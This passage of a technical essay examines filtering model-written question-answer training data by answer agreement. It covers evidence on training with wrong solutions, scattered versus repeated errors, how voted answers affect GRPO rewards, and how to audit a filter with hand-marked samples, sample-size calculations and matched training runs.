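Fan and colleagues deliberately included wrong answers in training data. They trained one version of a small reasoning model on its own solutions to 1,000 math problems, and another on only the 421 solutions that reached the right answer. The version trained on all 1,000 scored higher on two competitions, 50.0% to 43.3% on one and 53.3% to 33.3% on the other. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems and six. The full set was also more than twice as large as the filtered one, and they did not compare sets of equal size.

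The researchers attribute this to the loss of long solutions to hard problems, which filtering by correctness had removed. The spread of solution lengths fell to less than a quarter of its original value. An agreement filter would probably do the same, since answers to hard problems also vary more.

Training on only correct solutions can help, but wrong solutions can also be useful. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model learned from the solutions of a weaker 7-billion-parameter one. It scored 53.5% after training on only the correct solutions, 50.0% on all of them and 50.3% on only the wrong ones. A smaller model's score rose from 30.7% to 43.8% after training on only wrong solutions, which was better than training on all of them.

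*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) compared 50 correct solutions with 50 wrong ones and found that both activated a base model's reasoning about equally. With so few examples, the model was probably learning the form of a worked solution more than mathematics.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong answers can train a model better than correct solutions written by people. Rewording the human solutions with a model also helped, which suggests that models learn more easily from text close to their own style. Because the wrong and correct solutions also differed in style, the first result is evidence about style as much as about correctness.

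*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on explained answers to reading comprehension questions. As one would expect, training on only the correct answers gave the best model, training on all of them came second, and training on only the wrong ones came last.

The length of the responses could explain much of the difference. Training raises the probability of every token in a response. In a math solution of 10,000 tokens, a wrong final answer may take up five, and many of the steps before it may be sound. In a response that consists of the word "Three," the error is the whole lesson. Cheng's joined responses lie closer to the short end, because a few sentences of description lead straight to the answer. **Evidence that wrong math solutions do little harm is therefore a poor reason to leave short factual answers unfiltered.**

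Cheng's filter can also let through wrong reasoning that ends in a correct answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) studied models trained on such examples. In one test, they gave better final answers than models trained on correct reasoning, but their intermediate steps were less accurate, and much less accurate on one dataset. A developer who tests only final answers would miss the errors in those steps.

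### Scattered and systematic errors

The effect of a wrong answer may depend on whether other wrong answers resemble it. Suppose the training data contains many similar questions, and a fraction f(y) of them have an answer of type y. Supervised training minimizes

−Σ f(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to y. The minimum is at p(y) = f(y), so the model learns to give each answer as often as the data does. When it has to choose one, it picks the most frequent.

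Suppose only 40% of the answers are right. If the other 60% are spread evenly over six different mistakes, each mistake makes up 10% and the right answer is the most common. If they all repeat the same mistake, that mistake is the most common. A model trained on these answers can therefore average out scattered errors, but it learns a systematic error as it would any other pattern.

This limits how much agreement filters can help training. As in the thousand harbor questions, they are good at removing scattered errors, which training can partly average out anyway, but poor at removing repeated errors, which training cannot average out.

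The argument is simplified, because averaging works only if the data has enough similar questions for the model to learn the right pattern, and a large model can memorize individual wrong answers. In practice, filtering sometimes helps, as it did in Li and colleagues' test on scientific figures.

No experiment on model-written instruction data appears to have directly compared scattered and systematic errors at the same error rate. The studies of wrong solutions did not separate the two kinds. The results with poor intermediate steps in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* do show that models can learn wrong reasoning when it appears consistently in the training data.

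The missing experiment would not be difficult. A researcher could take questions with known answers and replace a fifth of the answers with random wrong ones. In a second copy, the researcher would replace the same answers with the wrong answer the generator gives most often to each question. Training a model on each copy and testing both on new questions would show how much worse repeated errors are than random ones.

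### Reinforcement learning on voted answers

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the stored response, including any errors. In reinforcement learning, the stored answer only determines which of the model's own attempts earn a reward, so a wrong answer can lead to incorrect attempts being rewarded and correct ones going unrewarded.

Many pipelines, including that of Si and colleagues, use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. In simplified form, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

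Suppose a photograph shows two fuel tanks, but the stored answer from the vote is "three". The model makes eight attempts and answers "three" in five of them and "two" in the other three. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the average reward is 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625. Each wrong attempt then has an advantage of +0.375 and each right one −0.625, so training makes the model more likely to answer incorrectly.

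If the stored answer is "nine," which the model never gives, all eight attempts earn zero, no attempt has an advantage, and the model doesn't change. The question wastes computing time but does no harm. A wrong answer chosen by vote is much more dangerous because it was the generator's most frequent answer. If the trained model is the same as the generator or similar to it, it will keep giving that answer and earning the reward.

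This may be one reason Yu and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning, found the vote more useful for rejecting questions than for correcting answers. Their filter also gave a clearer gain than Guha and colleagues found with supervised training on long solutions, but the two teams used different models, questions and tests, so the contrast is only suggestive. Training one model with each method on the same voted answers would be a better comparison.

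The same arithmetic strengthens the case for two-sided filters in reinforcement learning. If all eight attempts match the stored answer, every advantage is again zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The signal is strongest when about half of the attempts succeed. A developer therefore loses little here by dropping questions with unanimous answers, provided the answers come from the model being trained. A question that is easy for a strong generator may still be hard for a smaller model trained on its data.

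## Testing a filter before relying on it

A filter that worked for one generator may fail for another, because the errors that get through depend on which mistakes the generator repeats. A small team can test its own filter with a few hundred hand-marked pairs, followed by some matched training runs if it has the resources. For example, a filter might keep 3,000 of 10,000 generated pairs and discard the other 7,000.

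### Marking pairs by hand

To test a filter, researchers can draw 200 pairs at random from the kept ones and 200 from the discarded ones, shuffle them together, and give them to graders who don't know which is which. All the pairs need the same layout, since showing some as a joined response and others as two separate answers could reveal which pairs were kept. Malformed outputs need a separate count because they contain nothing to grade.

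The markers check each answer against the source text or the image. It helps if they write down their own answer first, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer look right. They then mark the pair as right, wrong, or having no single right answer. If the training data will include long answers, they should also check one other randomly chosen statement in each, since the filter tested only the part that supports the short answer.

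Reading the discarded pairs often shows why the filter rejects good ones. In *pdfQA* (2026), a set of questions about PDF documents, a filter rejected a question about the number of employees "according to the Employees table", probably because a document can contain several such tables. The team could fix such a fault by rewording a prompt.

Markers make mistakes too. In the *PADMÉ* study, three people judged each pair without seeing the filter's result, and two judges agreed on only 68% of pairs on average. They were judging qualities such as friendliness, so markers of factual questions should agree more often. Marking errors still make a filter look weaker than it is. If a marker is right with probability q on every pair, the measured gap in accuracy between two groups is the true gap multiplied by 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, a true gap of 16 points would look like 13. Two people should therefore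 mark the first 50 pairs separately, compare their marks and agree on rules before dividing up the rest.

### Yield, kept accuracy and recall

Suppose the markers find that 150 of the 200 kept pairs are right (75%) and 118 of the 200 discarded ones (59%). Applying those rates to the whole batch gives these counts:

| | Pairs | Share right | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 3,000 | 75% | 2,250 | 750 |
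| Discarded | 7,000 | 59% | 4,130 | 2,870 |
| All | 10,000 | 64% | 6,380 | 3,620 |

The yield is 30%, and accuracy rises from about 64% to 75%. Recall is 2,250 ÷ 6,380, or 35%, so the filter removed about 65% of the correct pairs. It also removed 79% of the wrong ones, but keeping 3,000 pairs at random would have removed about 70% of them.

Recall has to be calculated from the scaled-up counts. Dividing the 150 right answers in the kept sample by the 268 in both samples would give 56%, which is too high because kept pairs make up half of the marked pairs but only 30% of the batch.

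Published audits need the same correction. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) tested two filters used in building a benchmark by having eight researchers mark 480 items, half passed and half rejected. For one filter, 8 of the 120 passed items and 69 of the 120 rejected items were bad. From these counts, the paper reports that the filter caught 90% of the bad items (69 of 77), which is true only if the filter rejects half of everything it checks. If it rejected one item in five, and the same shares of passed and rejected items were bad, it would have caught 68%.

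*PADMÉ* avoided the problem by drawing a single sample of 150 pairs before filtering. The filter kept 88 of the 110 correctly labeled pairs, so its recall was 80%. A single sample is simpler, but if the filter keeps only 30% of pairs, the sample will contain few kept pairs.

With 200 pairs from each group, the 95% margin on the accuracy of the kept pairs is about plus or minus 6 points. The 11-point gain could be between 5 and 18 points, and recall could be between 32% and 39%. These ranges are narrow enough to show that this filter improves accuracy but discards most of the good data.

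### How many pairs to mark

The number needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. To tell an accuracy of p₁ from one of p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

pairs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

Cheng and colleagues measured scores of 64.3 before filtering and 75.1 after it on their medical data. If we treat these scores as percentages of correct answers, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.417 ÷ 0.0117, or about 280 pairs per group. The team marked 200, which would detect a true difference of that size about two times in three. Detecting a rise from 64% to only 70% takes about 960 pairs per group, and a rise from 64% to 67% takes about 3,900.

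Comparing kept pairs with discarded pairs takes less work than comparing kept pairs with the unfiltered batch, which contains them. In the example, the gap between kept and discarded pairs is 16 points, and 130 pairs per group are enough to detect it. Marking 400 pairs at three minutes each takes 20 hours.

A very small test can be misleading. In *BharatSynthQA*, Naik, Sharma and Agarwal (2026) generated 131,494 question-answer pairs about Indian temples and used a judge model to filter them. They chose the judge by comparing four candidates with human ratings on 20 pairs. The candidates agreed with people 89% to 92% of the time, a range of three points, but a single pair in 20 is worth five points, so the test gives very little evidence about which judge is best.

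The chosen judge kept 75% of the pairs. But when three people rated 200 pairs drawn before filtering, they called the answer fully correct in only 61% of their ratings. If those ratings are typical, at least 14 of every 75 kept pairs, or 18%, are not fully correct. Many of these may be nearly right, since people rated another 23% of the answers partially correct. If a filter keeps a larger share of pairs than was correct before filtering, some of the kept pairs must be wrong. A team can make this comparison before rating any kept pairs.

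### Finding out which errors repeat

The kept sample in the example contains 50 wrong answers. To classify each one, a tester can run the generator and the filter on the same question five more times. If the same wrong answer passes at least three times, it counts as a repeated error. Otherwise, it counts as a scattered error that happened to match.

The next step is to change each question in ways that should leave the answer the same, such as rewording it, shuffling its options, or cropping the image to the part that matters. If a change makes many of the repeated errors disappear, the filter should ask for the second answer in that form. Repeating each question with the image blanked out can also catch answers that didn't come from the image.

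A model from another family, which may not share the generator's mistakes, should then answer the questions from the image or source without seeing the stored answers. It should also be run on the 150 right pairs, to measure how much good data the extra check would remove. If it repeats 14 of the 50 wrong answers and matches 120 of the 150 right ones, adding it to the filter would raise the accuracy of the kept pairs from 75% to 90% (120 ÷ 134). The 3,000 kept pairs would shrink to about 2,000, and the right ones among them from 2,250 to 1,800.

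When the second model gives the same answer as the generator and the marker has judged it wrong, the marker may be mistaken. In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, all four missed the same six questions. On one of these, every model chose option D although the answer key gave B, so the key may be wrong. These cases are worth giving to a second marker.

### Comparing task types and difficulty

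If the yield for one task type or difficulty level is far from the average, the filter may be biased for or against that group, so extra pairs from it are worth marking. Questions can be sorted into easy, medium and hard by the untrained model's pass rate.

The temple questions probably needed this. The judge kept 51% of the explanatory answers and 80% of the rest, so explanations fell from 17% of the data to 12%. Yet people had rated explanatory answers fully correct about as often as the others (62% of ratings against 61%). The judge may have been too strict with explanations and too lenient with short answers. The sample had only 23 explanatory pairs, which is too few to be sure. Marking another hundred would have taken about a day.

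### Training on matched sets

To find out whether the filter also improves the trained model, train the same starting model on four sets:

- all 10,000 pairs
- a random 3,000 of them
- the 3,000 that the filter kept
- 3,000 that an independent verifier accepted

The verifier can be a strong model from another family that sees the image or source, and it can be tested on the 400 marked pairs. All four sets need the same answer format, which Cheng's ablation changed along with the filter. The random set should also have the same mix of task types as the filtered one, because otherwise a gain could come from dropping poems and other open requests.

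| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Filtered against random 3,000 | Whether the filter chooses better examples |
| Filtered against all 10,000 | Whether it is worth throwing the rest away |
| Random 3,000 against all 10,000 | How much quantity alone adds |
| Verified against filtered | How much there is to gain from removing errors that agreement misses |
| All 10,000 against the untrained model | Whether the unfiltered data helps at all |

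A team that can run only one comparison should compare the filtered set with the random one, because random selection is hard to beat. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested seven ways of choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000. Four scored below a random choice balanced across data sources, one of them by only 0.1 points. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024), most methods scored within the range of five random draws. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, found that selecting data can cost more than training on all of it. Ivison's methods choose examples by features such as similarity to the target task, not by agreement, but an agreement filter should be tested the same way.

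A filter's effect can be hard to judge without a random set of the same size for comparison. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained a model on records of AI agents working at a command line, with and without the records that failed a verifier. On one kind of task, dropping the failures cut the data from 35,100 records to 25,400 and barely changed the score, from 56.0 to 56.4. On a harder kind, it cut the data from 7,100 to 3,500 and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4, which suggests that the failed records were worth dropping there. But a model trained on a random 3,500 of those records might have scored below 53.2 because it had half the data, in which case the filter's choice of records helped by more than the 2.2-point gain.

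The comparison with the untrained model matters because training on model-written data can do harm. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3-4B write solutions and then check them in several stages. Training on the unfiltered code solutions made the model worse at coding than it was before, while training on the filtered ones made it better. When the model wrote few solutions per question, the strictest filter settings left too little data to train on. A team unsure where to set its threshold should try at least two settings.

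Each set needs several training runs, with a fresh random 3,000 each time. Ivison and colleagues did this three times for their random baseline. Lee and Liang's error bars cover repeated test runs, which leaves out the variation between training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, detecting a gain of δ takes about

15.7 × (σ ÷ δ)²

runs per set. A two-point gain with σ = 1 takes four or five runs. *Terminal-Universe* gives a spread of 2.1 to 2.7 points around its scores on the harder tasks. If those are standard deviations between runs, confirming the 2.2-point gain would take nearly 20 runs per set. A team that can't afford this should treat a gain of that size as a guess.

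Another useful control is to train on 3,000 discarded pairs. If these train as good a model as the kept ones, the filter is measuring something that doesn't matter to training. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) ran a similar control in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. They filtered model-written course reviews using another model's scores for how well the text supported each label, and also trained on a random set of the same size and on the lowest-scoring reviews. The filtered reviews gave better results than the random ones on one of two sets of real student feedback, while the lowest-scoring reviews ruined performance on both.

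The test should also include questions like the ones behind the repeated errors, with answers that people have checked. If the generator calls every water tower a fuel tank, for example, a general benchmark may never reveal it.

### Warning signs

If nearly all the pairs agree before filtering, the filter has little to remove. The questions may be easy, the long answer may be copying the short one, or the judge may accept everything. One way to test the judge is to replace the short answers in 100 pairs with plausible wrong ones. The judge should reject almost all of these pairs. If it does, the next test is to generate the long answers again without the short ones in context and see whether agreement falls.

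The filter should keep a smaller share of pairs as questions get harder. If it keeps a larger share, the generator is probably repeating mistakes on the hard ones, as in the invented harbor data, where the filter kept 74% of the water-tower pairs and only 50% of the others. Hard questions may also have fewer possible answers, so the first step is to compare the shares within one answer format. If the pattern remains, the next step is to mark another 100 pairs from the hardest group and use an outside check for that group.

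A judge that shares the generator's weights may make the same mistakes. Cheng's generator was developed from a vision-language model built on Llama-3-8B, which is also the judge. This judge only compares two texts, which reduces the risk, but it could still miss some of the generator's errors, such as confusing two drug names. One way to check is to have a judge from another model family label 200 pairs and then read the pairs on which the two judges disagree. Using a different model from the same company is a weaker remedy. *pdfQA* used GPT-4o-mini to answer questions and GPT-4.1-mini to grade the answers, to avoid bias toward a model's own answers, but OpenAI made both models.

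It is also a bad sign if the discarded samples are nearly as good as the kept ones. In *BioGraphletQA* (2026), a set of biomedical questions, an expert gave the accepted pairs consistently high scores and the rejected ones poor scores. When the difference is small, reading 30 of the discarded samples can reveal a common reason for their rejection, such as a date format that the judge fails to match.

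### Choosing what to do

Agreement alone is enough when the kept pairs are clearly more accurate than the discarded ones, most of their remaining errors are scattered, and the filtered set trains a better model than a random one. It works best on factual questions with many possible answers, and when new questions are easy enough to get that losing two-thirds of the good ones doesn't matter. Stopping as soon as the samples reach a consensus can also reduce the number needed. In Ding's data, this took about 20 samples per question instead of 50, and the majority answers were no less accurate.

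An outside check is worth adding when most of the errors in the kept sample are repeated ones, when the data is meant to teach exceptions, such as a lesion on a scan, or when voted answers will decide the rewards in reinforcement learning. The best check is against the source or image itself, and the next best is a stronger model from another family. If neither is available, people can check the groups with the most repeated errors.

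It is better not to filter by agreement if the kept pairs are no better than the discarded ones, or if the full set trains a better model than the filtered one. The full set is most likely to train the better model when the data consists of long solutions from a strong generator, as in the tests by Guha and colleagues. Open-ended requests are best left out of the filter. If data is scarce, it may be better to correct the doubtful pairs by hand than to discard them.
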